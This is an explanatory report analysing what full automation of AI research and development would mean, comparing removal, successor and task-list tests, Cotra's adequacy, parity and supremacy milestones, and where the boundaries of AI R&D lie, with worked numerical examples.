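# What would count as full automation of AI research and development

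## What do people mean when they say AI research will be fully automated?

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most advanced systems, already have their own models do a large part of this work, and people inside and outside these companies talk about a time when the models will do all of it. As early as 1964, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than humans would set off an "intelligence explosion", since it could design better machines. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "full automation" to mean that AI systems drive the entire process of AI research and development. Under this definition,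 a fully automated company might have no researchers left, or it might still employ researchers it could do without.

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), "We are not there yet". OpenAI reported in the November 2026 edition of *Research acceleration* that its agents (AI systems that carry out many-step work with software tools) complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It also reported that humans are still central to the work. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated this autumn that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025.

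### From idea to release

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, begins as a collection of ideas for improving on the last one. For example, a researcher might suspect that a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. She designs an experiment to test this, usually on a small model because it takes less computing power to train. Someone writes the code, and someone launches the training run on a cluster of specialised chips and watches for crashes and other problems. The researcher then analyses the results and judges whether the gain is real and would survive in a far larger model. If she thinks so, the company decides whether to build the change into its next large run and, once the resulting model has been tested, whether to release it. As OpenAI observed in the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), capabilities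 advance only when all the steps go right together, so a failure at any one of them can hold up the rest.

Ideas still come mostly from people. Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) that, for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every idea they named as central. This changed a little with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Researchers in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification.

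Agents have gone further in designing experiments, at least when someone else sets the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and Anthropic adds that the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

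The share of code written by models is a poor measure of how much work people still put into it. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey whose title means "recursive self-improvement", reports that models write over 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes there involve little human interaction.

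Agents do some of the later steps much better than others. OpenAI's November figures put their unaided success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that serves finished models to users. The rate was 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). OpenAI cautions that part of the growth in its success rates may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate. The rates also exclude work that nobody tries to delegate, which includes most of the decisions at the start and end of the process. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning accounted for a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote between January and August.

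### Tasks, jobs and the whole process

A task is one piece of work with a recognisable end, such as fixing a bug in an experiment's code. A job is the set of tasks one person is responsible for. Toner and colleagues describe two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, fix bugs and keep the runs going. AI could take over the engineer's entire job without taking over the scientist's. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 455* that today's systems can automate vast parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that nobody yet knows how much of the research they can do.

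Jobs change as AI takes over some of their tasks. Engineers at Anthropic who used to write code now direct and review what Claude writes, and their reviewing has become a new bottleneck. Other tasks disappear. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell as agents got better at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them.

The process is the whole chain from idea to release, and it can depend on people long after machines have taken over most of its tasks. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, illustrates this on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, with farming, where machines now do tasks such as ploughing. Removing tractors and other machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%, while removing the people would cut them by 100%, because the machines would sit idle. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because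 each depends on the other.

### What the usual numbers measure

Most published figures on AI research concern tasks, or people who work with AI. Few concern the process.

A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR tracks it for the leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which means that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take an expert 12 hours, however long the model itself took. Anthropic estimates that these horizons have recently been doubling roughly every four months. They are measured on tasks with clear criteria for success, however, and Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that horizons are far shorter on the messier work inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's own data support him.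 Agents there complete 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, which suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours or less on real assignments, whereas METR had measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview months earlier. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the models differ and OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate.

*Uplift* is how much faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate their own gains. Even an exact figure would not measure what the AI could do alone, because a tool can make people much more productive and still need them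 to operate it, as a tractor needs a farmer.

*Marginal product* is an economist's term for the extra output from adding one more unit of an input while everything else stays the same. If a laboratory hires one more researcher without adding computing power, and its models improve 0.1% faster as a result, that 0.1% is her marginal product. It does not determine what would happen if all the researchers left.

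### Three statements that sound alike

Cotra considers AI research fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. This can be called the removal test. Cotra concedes that the 25% threshold is arbitrary.

Anthropic's standard is recursive self-improvement, which in its strict sense requires an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It is "recursive" because each generation builds the next. Huxiu makes explicit an implicit condition of this definition, that the improvement must last. A model that reaches a better answer by computing for longer doesn't qualify, because the model itself hasn't changed. This report calls this standard the successor test.

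Others use a task-list test. They list the tasks in AI research, rate how far AI does each one, and call the work automated once every task has the top rating. Epoch AI, a research institute, has drawn up such a list in six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate), and Anthropic publishes an index based on ratings of this kind.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and engineers, and its models gain 10 points a year on some index of capability. If the staff left, its AI systems would keep improving the models by 8 points a year. Progress would slow by 20%, so the company passes the removal test. But the staff still choose which projects get computing power, throw out results they distrust and approve each large training run, and the company has never produced a model without them. If the successor test is judged by what actually happens, the company fails it. It also fails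 the task-list test, because on a list of 60 tasks its AI systems get the top rating for 57 and a lower one for the three that the staff have kept.

Suppose that a few years later the AI systems have the top rating on all 60 tasks, so the company passes the task-list test. But the list describes the work as it was when the list was written. The staff have since moved on to a problem that is not on it, such as a new kind of failure that appears only in very large training runs. The company gains 20 points a year with the staff but would gain only 8 without them, because the failures would go unrepaired. The loss is now 60%, so the company fails the removal test that it passed before, even though its AI systems have not become worse at anything. Researchers keep finding that further progress needs contributions that AI cannot yet make, a dynamic that Toner and colleagues call the "expanding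 pie."

The successor test is also ambiguous, because of the word "capable". If AI systems only need to be *able* to build a successor alone, the imagined company passed at the outset. So would a much weaker company whose systems could progress by 10 points a year with staff but only half a point without them, a 95% drop. If the systems must actually build a successor without people, a company fails if a single engineer has to approve the training run, however little she contributes. The test is therefore far easier to pass than Cotra's on the first reading and in some respects harder on the second. In Anthropic's account of a future with full recursive self-improvement, people still do oversight, validation and verification, so whether a model has developed its successor "fully autonomously" depends on whether checking counts as part of development.

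### Why the definition matters

Cotra warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. For example, she guesses that AI systems will be able to make at least some progress by themselves in a couple of years, but that it will take about five years before human researchers would only slow them down. Forecasts from different people are even harder to compare. Clark puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, by which he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor. OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works under human supervision. Both could happen in the same year without anyone losing a job, because Clark is forecasting a capability and OpenAI's system would still have human supervisors.

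Company safety rules also depend on such wording. OpenAI's safety framework has a category for AI self-improvement. According to the company's safety documentation, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model released outside the company to reach the "High" threshold in that category, while GPT-6.2 Sol falls short. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which a company can cross while still employing all its researchers. After reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

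Toner and colleagues warn that people may lose the ability to understand and control the research, and that they may have too little time to react to what it produces. Control depends on what people still do and understand in the research, while the time to react depends on its pace, which can rise steeply even while researchers remain indispensable.

The definition a law uses could decide whether it applies to anyone. OpenAI wants AI companies to be required to track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement, which its November report defines as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". By that definition, the process is well under way, so companies would have to start reporting immediately. A law that used Anthropic's strict definition and applied only to companies that had met it would not bind anyone yet.

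## Could the humans be removed, or do they merely add nothing?

The claim that a company no longer needs its researchers may mean that it could lose all of them and carry on, or that it would gain nothing by hiring another. A company can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Let F(H, A) stand for a company's research output, where H is the number of human researchers and A is the amount of AI labour. Output here means the pace at which the company's models improve, in points a year on some index of capability. F(H, A) is the pace with everyone at work, F(0, A) is the pace that the AI systems would keep up alone, and F(H, 0) is the pace of the people alone. The *removal loss* is the share of the pace that would vanish along with the people:

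removal loss = 1 − F(0, A) / F(H, A)

In the same notation, the *marginal product* of one more researcher is:

marginal product = F(H + 1, A) − F(H, A)

Cotra's removal test puts a limit of 25% on the removal loss and none on the marginal product.

### Two companies with 1,000 researchers each

Imagine two companies, Alder and Birch, that each employ 1,000 researchers and use a fixed amount of AI labour. Alder's pace is

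F = 100 + 0.02H

Alder's AI systems alone would gain 100 points a year, and each of its 1,000 researchers adds another 0.02, for a total of 120. Without the researchers, Alder would lose 20 of those 120 points, or about 17%, so it passes Cotra's test. Yet every researcher still adds something, and they all add the same amount.

Birch's pace is

F = 100 + 100(1 − e^(−H/100))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The part in brackets is zero when Birch has no researchers and climbs towards one as it hires them, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The first researcher adds about one point. With 1,000 researchers the pace is 199.995, and since it can never go above 200, one more would add only about 0.00005 points. But if all of them left, the pace would fall to 100. Birch would lose half its progress and fail Cotra's test by a wide margin, although it would hardly notice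 the departure of any single researcher.

| Researchers | Alder's pace | Birch's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | 200 |
| 200 | 104 | 186.5 |
| 100 | 102 | 163.2 |
| 70 | 101.4 | 150.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |

Birch could let 800 people go and slow down by less than 7%. With only 70 researchers, it would slow down by just under 25%. Diminishing returns like these are plausible wherever people mainly contribute a limited number of judgements, such as noticing that a line of work has gone wrong. A few dozen people can make most of these judgements, and the next few hundred would mostly repeat them.

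Some evidence supports the steep start of Birch's curve. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes giving AI agents one or two hours of written guidance and then leaving them to work almost unaided on two very large software projects. The agents did what looks like three to twelve months of useful work. The author expects "pretty large returns" if a person gives such agents 15 minutes of tips every so often, for example once a day, because they make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project. If so, the first 15 minutes of human attention are worth far more than the eighth hour. However, the agents could easily check their results on these projects. On a hard AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mainly because they were bad at finding good ideas and deciding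 which to pursue, a weakness that 15 minutes of tips a day might not fix.

Today's companies are probably not on the flat part of the curve. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. Alder would lose 15% from such a cut, and Birch 18%. Chan and colleagues give no figure, but "dramatically" suggests a larger loss than either.

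### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also proposes three milestones that don't depend on an arbitrary percentage. She calls them adequacy, parity and supremacy.

A sector reaches *adequacy* when its machines can make some progress without people, however slowly. In symbols, F(0, A) > 0, so the removal loss is below 100%. Cotra points out that no major sector of the economy has ever reached adequacy, and she doubts that AI research has. If giant teams of agents replaced all the human researchers and engineers, she thinks the agents would probably get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. She is not certain, because agents can already run for a long time, instruct other agents and leave notes for them. Tens of thousands of them, writing terrible code for years, might eventually advance the frontier a little. She expects adequacy within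 a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked if it had already happened.

*Parity* comes when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people. In other words, the AI systems alone would make faster progress than the people alone, or F(0, A) > F(H, 0). Cotra guesses that AI research will reach parity a couple of years after adequacy. People will probably still be better at many subtasks then, so handing those subtasks to AI would still do real damage to progress.

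At *supremacy*, removing the people would speed up the work. F(0, A) is greater than F(H, A), so the removal loss is negative, as it would be in chess, where a human partner can only make a computer play worse. Cotra expects AI research to reach supremacy within a year of parity, because a company at parity would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, who would rapidly improve the AI systems further. She applies the same milestones separately to AI production, which covers the chips, factories and power plants that AI systems depend on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about whether machines will ever be able to handle production without people.

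If removing the people would reduce a company's progress by 70%, removing the AI would not necessarily reduce it by the other 30%. The two losses add up to more than 100% whenever people and machines do more together than the sum of what each could do alone, as in the farming example in the previous section. Suppose that a company's people would gain 20 points a year by themselves, its AI systems 30, and the two together 100. Removing the people reduces progress by 70% and removing the AI reduces it by 80%, which makes 150%. Half of the progress requires both, so adding the two losses counts that half twice. The total can also be less than 100%. If the people could gain 70 points alone and the AI systems 80, because each can do most of the other's work, and the two together still gain 100, the losses are 20% and 30%. The losses add up to exactly 100% only if the joint pace equals the sum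 of the two separate ones.

This affects where Cotra's 25% belongs among her milestones. She describes it as somewhat beyond parity, which is about right if people and AI can largely replace each other. The company with 70 and 80 points, for example, has reached parity and would lose 20% of its progress without its people. But when people and AI depend heavily on each other, a company can reach parity long before it could do without its staff. The company with 20 and 30 points has also reached parity, yet it would lose 70% of its progress without its people.

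A large speedup doesn't establish parity either. A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, asked whether AI could make software development 10 or 100 times faster before companies could lay off their engineers. It could. Suppose AI made a company 100 times faster but could do nothing without people to direct it. The company would lose 99% of its pace by giving up the AI and 100% by giving up the people, so it would fall short of parity, and even of adequacy.

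The AI Futures Project uses a form of parity for programming. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that could replace all of a project's human coders and keep the project moving as fast as those coders would without any AI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their median dates for the milestone earlier, Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030.

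The two criteria are easy to confuse in the project's next milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". Its formal condition is that the AI's research taste, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, equals that of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the project's best one. This compares AI alone with people alone. Two equally good researchers can still do better together than apart, so an AI could meet the condition while people still improved its results. But the *AI Futures Model* also describes the milestone as an AI that makes all human researchers obsolete, which sounds like a claim that people would add nothing.

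Supremacy compares the whole staff with no staff, so a company can reach it while some of its people are still useful. Suppose a company's research pace is 95 with all 1,000 of its researchers, 100 with none and 110 with 20. It has reached supremacy, because it is faster with none than with all 1,000, but it would do best to keep 20.

People might also slow a company down while their judgement is still better than the AI's, because they take too long to give it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes a report from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A session that never waited could work five times as many hours. It would accomplish more once an hour of unassisted work was worth more than a fifth of an hour of assisted work, provided that the company had enough chips to run the extra hours.

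### After the staff leave

Cotra says that her definition leaves a lot to make more precise. Some of the missing details could change whether a company passes.

Her definition sets no period over which to measure the slowdown. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. If the staff left just after starting one, and the agents kept it from crashing, the company could release a better model a few months later and appear to be doing well without them, although the former staff would deserve most of the credit. Measuring over several years might give a very different result. Suppose a company gains 10 points a year with its staff, but without them would gain 9 in the first year, 6 in the second and 2 in the third, as the AI systems used up the good ideas the researchers had left behind. The removal loss is 10% in the first year and 80% in the third. Over all three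 years the company gains 17 points instead of 30, a loss of 43%, so it fails a test that it would have passed after the first year.

The loss could also shrink over time as the AI systems build better successors. A company that fails in its first year without people might pass in its third. But the third-year result would depend on AI systems that didn't exist when the staff left, so it is partly a forecast of what those systems will be able to do. A year is probably a reasonable compromise, because it allows time for several rounds of experiments and at least one large training run.

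The result of removing the humans could depend on how much notice the company gets. If it fired everyone overnight, its agents might fail because they lacked passwords, permission to spend money or knowledge that no one had written down. Such a failure would be little evidence about the AI's ability. Forecasters who define similar milestones often allow for this. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, an essay that proposes a rival way to measure AI's contribution, allows about six months for people to learn to work with a new system, and the AI Futures Project gives an AI that matches top human experts three months to prepare before it has to take over remote jobs. But with six months' notice, 1,000 researchers could plan enough experiments to keep the agents busy for a year or two, and the company would seem to run without them while it carried out their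 plans.

For parity, the people also need advance notice that the AI will be removed. Engineers who haven't written code by hand for two years would do badly in their first month without AI, and much better after a year of practice. It is also unclear what counts as removing the AI. A commenter on *A breakdown of AI capability levels* pointed out that companies training reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, use other models to produce training data and grade answers. Without those other models, the method might stop working, so even a fairly weak model could look indispensable. The author replied that he meant only AI doing work that employees might otherwise do. That seems the right choice for parity too, though he admits it makes the definition less precise.

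The money saved by firing staff can matter even more, because the company could spend it on computing power for more AI labour. If this raised the pace of Alder's AI systems from 100 to 110, Alder's removal loss would fall from 17% to 8%. If it raised their pace to 125, Alder would move faster without its staff than with them, and would have reached supremacy although its AI systems were no more capable than before. Even then, Birch would lose more than a third of its progress. The AI Futures Project limits this effect by capping the AI's computing power at 5% of the company's total for the Automated Coder and at 1% for the Superhuman AI Researcher's choice of experiments. Keeping the AI's budget fixed makes sense when testing whether AI can do the researchers' work, but a prediction of what a company would do should let it spend the savings.

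A more serious problem is that Cotra measures progress by "technical progress on relevant benchmarks", and models do better on benchmarks partly because companies train them with more computing power each year. *A breakdown of AI capability levels* assumes, as a rough guess, that two-fifths of AI progress comes from better software and the rest chiefly from more computing power. If a company's AI systems had no new ideas and could only repeat the existing recipe on ever larger clusters of chips, firing its staff would slow its progress by only 40%, as long as it kept buying chips. To bring the loss below 25% and pass Cotra's test, the AI systems would have to supply a little over 15 of the missing 40 percentage points, or about three-eighths of the usual software progress. The company could therefore pass a test of "full automation" with AI that delivers well under half of the software improvements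 that its people and AI used to make together. This is a good reason to hold training compute constant when measuring progress. On the same rough split, a company that barely passed Cotra's test would then have a removal loss of more than 60%.

The result also depends on whose researchers leave. Cotra's test removes the technical staff of one company, but her milestones remove people from the whole sector. A company without researchers could still copy ideas from rivals and universities that had kept theirs. It might lose 20% of its progress if only its own staff left, and far more if everyone else's stopped work too. Testing whether AI research as a whole could continue without people therefore requires removing researchers everywhere, since the single-company test only shows whether one company could manage without its own.

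No company is likely to settle these questions by experiment. Cotra expects that nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems when they had only just become adequate at it, so that point could pass unnoticed. A later trial would still be risky, because the staff would take jobs with competitors and the company might not get them back if its agents got stuck. Asking whether a company would rather give up its engineers or its AI doesn't solve the problem, because no company has to choose. The reader who asked about 100-fold speed-ups also asked how anyone would know that the Automated Coder had arrived, and doubted that the preference would ever be clear.

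The remaining option is to rely on judgement. In her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that progress would "basically grind to a halt" if a company fired its technical staff at the time and tried to have AI do everything. She gave a 10% chance that the leading company would pass her test by the end of the year. The Redwood Research post puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. The two forecasts may be based on different periods, budgets or measures of progress.

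### Jobs, dependence and speed

The marginal product is the better guide to jobs. A company has reason to keep hiring as long as the next person brings in more than she costs. Suppose that a point of progress is worth $500 million a year and a researcher costs $2 million. Each researcher at Alder brings in $10 million, so Alder should keep all 1,000 and look for more, even though it passed Cotra's test and could manage without them. Birch failed the test and couldn't manage without its researchers, but it should still lay off around 450 of them, because beyond about the 550th each one costs more than she brings in. Cotra also expects people to remain involved. She imagines that full automation would feel like human researchers setting broad goals for teams of thousands of agents, where each goal would once have taken several people years.

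Judging how far a company depends on people requires knowing the removal loss. This dependence matters politically. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that a reduced need for human researchers could put control over AI development into fewer hands and weaken society's oversight of it. Researchers who object to a project can refuse to work on it, but the threat is effective only if their refusal would harm the project. If all the researchers refused, Birch's pace would halve and Alder's would drop by a sixth. But Birch's managers could keep the loss under 25% if they found just 70 people willing to carry on, which leaves the other 930 with very little power. It is therefore worth estimating the loss at several staff sizes and not only at zero, because a high removal loss may mean that a company depends on its researchers as a body, or only that it needs a few dozen of them.

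*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* has a stricter standard, under which the transfer to AI is complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions without people. Alder might well fail this standard, because its researchers could still have the authority to stop a training run even if the company would barely slow down without them. Authority matters as much as the removal loss when judging who is in control.

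Neither the removal loss nor the marginal product is good for forecasting speed, because both depend on the company's staff and pace at the time. Suppose a company gains 10 points a year today, and in a few years gains 100 with its staff but would gain 40 without them. Its removal loss would be 60%, which clearly fails the test, yet its AI systems alone would progress four times as fast as the whole company does today. A more useful comparison for forecasting speed is between F(0, A), the pace of the AI systems alone, and the pace at some fixed date. The Automated Coder has a baseline of this kind, because it is compared with present-day coders who have no AI.

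*A breakdown of AI capability levels* measures AI by how many times faster a company's employees would have to work to provide the same benefit, assuming the company spends as much on computing power for AI assistance as on salaries. This measure applies while all the staff are still at work, so it doesn't require imagining them removed. Its author guesses that AI worth a threefold speed-up of the employees would make overall AI progress about 1.6 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up about 3.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on things other than labour. These guesses are rough, but they address pace directly.

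Removing the humans matters for speed mainly because AI that can work alone can multiply without waiting for people. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They argue that this could greatly speed up progress by asking readers to imagine the reverse, a world with a tenth of today's researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland make a similar argument in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. If a laboratory with far fewer researchers and much less time, but the same total computing power, would make much less progress, then a laboratory with a huge automated workforce should make much more.

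Birch is a counterexample to the general form of this argument. It would lose half its progress without its researchers, but a million more of them would add practically nothing. So a large loss from removing labour doesn't show that adding labour would bring a large gain. Showing that requires evidence about how much progress additional research effort produces. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, based on the history of three subfields of AI, which suggest that after full automation the growth in AI labour would more than make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If that held and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the uncertainty is substantial, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back.

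## Where does AI research and development end?

An AI company could dismiss all its programmers and research scientists and still depend on many people. Technicians would replace failed chips in its data centres, contractors would write and grade examples for its training data, and factory workers in Taiwan would make its next chips. Whether research at such a company counts as fully automated depends on whether these jobs are part of AI research and development.

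One could draw the line in at least four places. The *software boundary* includes only work on algorithms and code. The *company boundary* adds the rest of an AI company's technical work, such as preparing data, testing models, keeping the chips running and serving finished models to users. The *chip boundary* adds the design and manufacture of chips. The *whole-chain boundary* adds everything that chip factories and data centres depend on, including power stations, construction, robots and mines.

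Suppose that a company's models gain 100 points in a year with everyone at work. If the people who do the software work stopped and AI systems took over, the models would gain 85, so the removal loss at the software boundary is 15%. If the people who do the company's other technical work stopped too, the models would gain 70, a loss of 30% at the company boundary. If everyone who designs or makes chips also stopped, the loss at the chip boundary would be only 40%, because the company already owns most of the chips it will use that year. If everyone in the whole chain stopped, the loss at the whole-chain boundary would be about 99%, because the power would fail within a week. With Cotra's limit of 25%, the company passes only at the software boundary. Over five years, the loss at the chip boundary would be much larger, because the old chips would wear out and no new ones would arrive.

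### Better software, better chips and more chips

The software boundary suits people who study how fast AI could improve. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, counts nearly everything except the hardware as software. This includes a model's structure, the algorithms that train it, techniques for obtaining good data, and "scaffolding", the programs around a model that let it use tools or work with other models.

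"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" traces AI progress to better software or more computing power. Computing power grows when companies spend more on chips or hardware researchers design better ones. AI could therefore speed up its own development through three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems find improvements that make their successors more capable on the same chips. In the chip-technology loop, they design better chips, which can run more capable AI. In the chip-production loop, they help build more factories and make more chips, which can run more AI.

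Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant to find out whether the software loop could produce very rapid progress by itself. A software improvement can go straight into the next training run, whereas a new chip has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. The software boundary is a sensible choice for anyone worried mainly about speed but a poor one for judging how far AI depends on people, because the software loop could run while people still did all the work in chip factories.

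Even the software boundary is unclear. The AI that Eth and Davidson imagine could replace any remote research and development worker at a leading AI company, which excludes technicians who replace failed chips by hand. But some of Google's remote workers design the company's chips, so AI that could replace all of its remote researchers and engineers could also design chips, though it couldn't make them.

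### Two definitions of research and development

Toner and colleagues define AI research and development broadly. They include collecting data, making tools for models to use, and designing and manufacturing better hardware, insofar as this work makes AI systems more capable, so their definition covers chip factories. Yet when they break the work down into tasks, they list only those of research scientists and engineers, and they describe running experiments and training AI systems as the core functions. A company could automate every task on their list while people still made all its chips. Read literally, their definition would require chip factories to be automated too, but Toner and colleagues probably wouldn't insist on this, since the workshop was mostly about what happens inside AI companies.

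The word "improved" is also ambiguous. A factory that makes the first batch of a faster chip is manufacturing improved hardware. It is less clear whether the ten-millionth copy counts, although companies improve their models partly by buying more copies of existing chips.

Governments compile their research statistics with the help of the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a set of guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries. Under these guidelines, an activity has to meet five criteria to count as research and development:

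- **Novel:** it aims at findings that are new, in a company's case to the whole industry.
- **Creative:** it rests on original ideas and goes beyond routine changes.
- **Uncertain:** nobody can know at the outset exactly what it will produce, cost or require in time.
- **Systematic:** someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
- **Transferable or reproducible:** other researchers could use or repeat the results.

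By the OECD's criteria, much of the work at an AI company isn't research and development. Trying out a new way to train a model clearly qualifies, but fixing a bug in finished software doesn't, and neither does a routine test, even if a researcher runs it. Collecting data counts only when it is an integral part of a research project. Mass production, fundraising, cleaning and security don't count. A single job can therefore include both research and development and other work, and an engineer might switch between them several times a day.

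In the manual, the OECD also reasons that routine changes aren't creative and that "a human input is inherent to creativity", so every project requires a researcher and every organisation that does research and development has at least one. Taken literally, this means that a company whose AI systems did everything would no longer be doing research and development. The OECD assumed that only people can do work that isn't routine. That was a fair assumption for statisticians in 2015, but it is hard to maintain now that Anthropic's agents have designed their own experiments on an open problem. The five criteria remain useful if one judges creativity by the work and not by who or what did it.

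### Labellers, users, testers and technicians

In the table below, "in" means that a function has to run without people before AI research is fully automated at that boundary.

| Function | Software | Company | Chip | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devising and testing training methods | In | In | In | In |
| Inventing new kinds of training data | In | In | In | In |
| Labelling and grading data | Out | In | In | In |
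| Testing models for safety | Out | In | In | In |
| Repairing the company's servers | Out | In | In | In |
| Serving models to users | Out | In | In | In |
| Designing chips | Out | Out | In | In |
| Making chips | Out | Out | In | In |
| Generating power and mining ores | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Giving feedback as a user | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Raising money and hiring | Out | Out | Out | Disappears |

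The people who label and grade training data are the hardest to classify. A labeller might mark which of two answers is better, while an expert grader, such as a mathematician, might write problems and check a model's proofs. Eth and Davidson treat new and better forms of data as software, but they group larger amounts of familiar data with computing power. On this view, the researcher who invents a grading scheme does software work, while the labour of the thousand people who apply it is an outside input, like electricity.

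The OECD would count the work of labellers and mathematicians who produce data for an AI company as research and development if the company gathered the data mainly for a research project, but it wouldn't necessarily include them in the headcount. When a staffing agency supplies a clerk and can replace her without asking the company, her cost goes into the research budget but she isn't in the headcount. A labeller from an agency is in much the same position. A mathematician whom the company chooses by name and brings into the project is included if she spends at least a tenth of the year on it, or about 20 working days. If a company hired 500 mathematicians for ten days each, they would do 25 years of full-time work between them, but none would appear in the headcount.

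This rule keeps small contributions from inflating national statistics, but it could hide a company's dependence on people. In the earlier example, the company's progress fell from 85 points to 70 when the people who did its other technical work stopped. If labellers and graders contributed 12 of those 15 points, the company could reclassify them as suppliers and reduce its removal loss, measured at the company boundary, from 30% to 18%. It would then pass Cotra's test without any change in its AI.

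As worded, Cotra's test removes a company's "members of technical staff" but leaves its contractors at work. A company could therefore pass by moving its researchers to an outside firm. The OECD avoids this problem in its statistics by counting outside workers who are fully integrated into a company's projects, and it notes that an organisation could do research with no researchers of its own. A removal test should likewise remove these outside workers along with the company's own staff.

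AI is already taking over some of the work on data. Toner and colleagues report that companies use models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, which would previously have required human judgement. At their workshop, an employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal AI tools to produce around a thousand training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks), far more than he could have made alone. Even if AI never needed another human grader, it would still have learned from text that people wrote. That shouldn't count against full automation, because a removal test concerns what happens after people stop working, and the text they had already written would still be available.

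Users supply data too, for example by rating answers. The OECD doesn't count volunteers in clinical trials as research personnel, although the trials are research and couldn't take place without them. Similarly, a company that needed users' reactions to improve its models would depend on people, but not on people who do research. AI has to manage without users only at the whole-chain boundary, which allows no human involvement.

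Safety testing might fall outside Toner and colleagues' definition, because finding out whether a model is dangerous doesn't make it more capable. A company could then claim full automation even if people spent six weeks testing every model. How much this testing would slow research depends on when it happens. Researchers often use new models before their release, so tests required only before release would delay customers' access but not research, whereas tests required before internal use would delay both. The OECD counts inventing a new test as research and running a standard one as routine, but this distinction is of little help here because a routine test can delay a company for as long as an original one.

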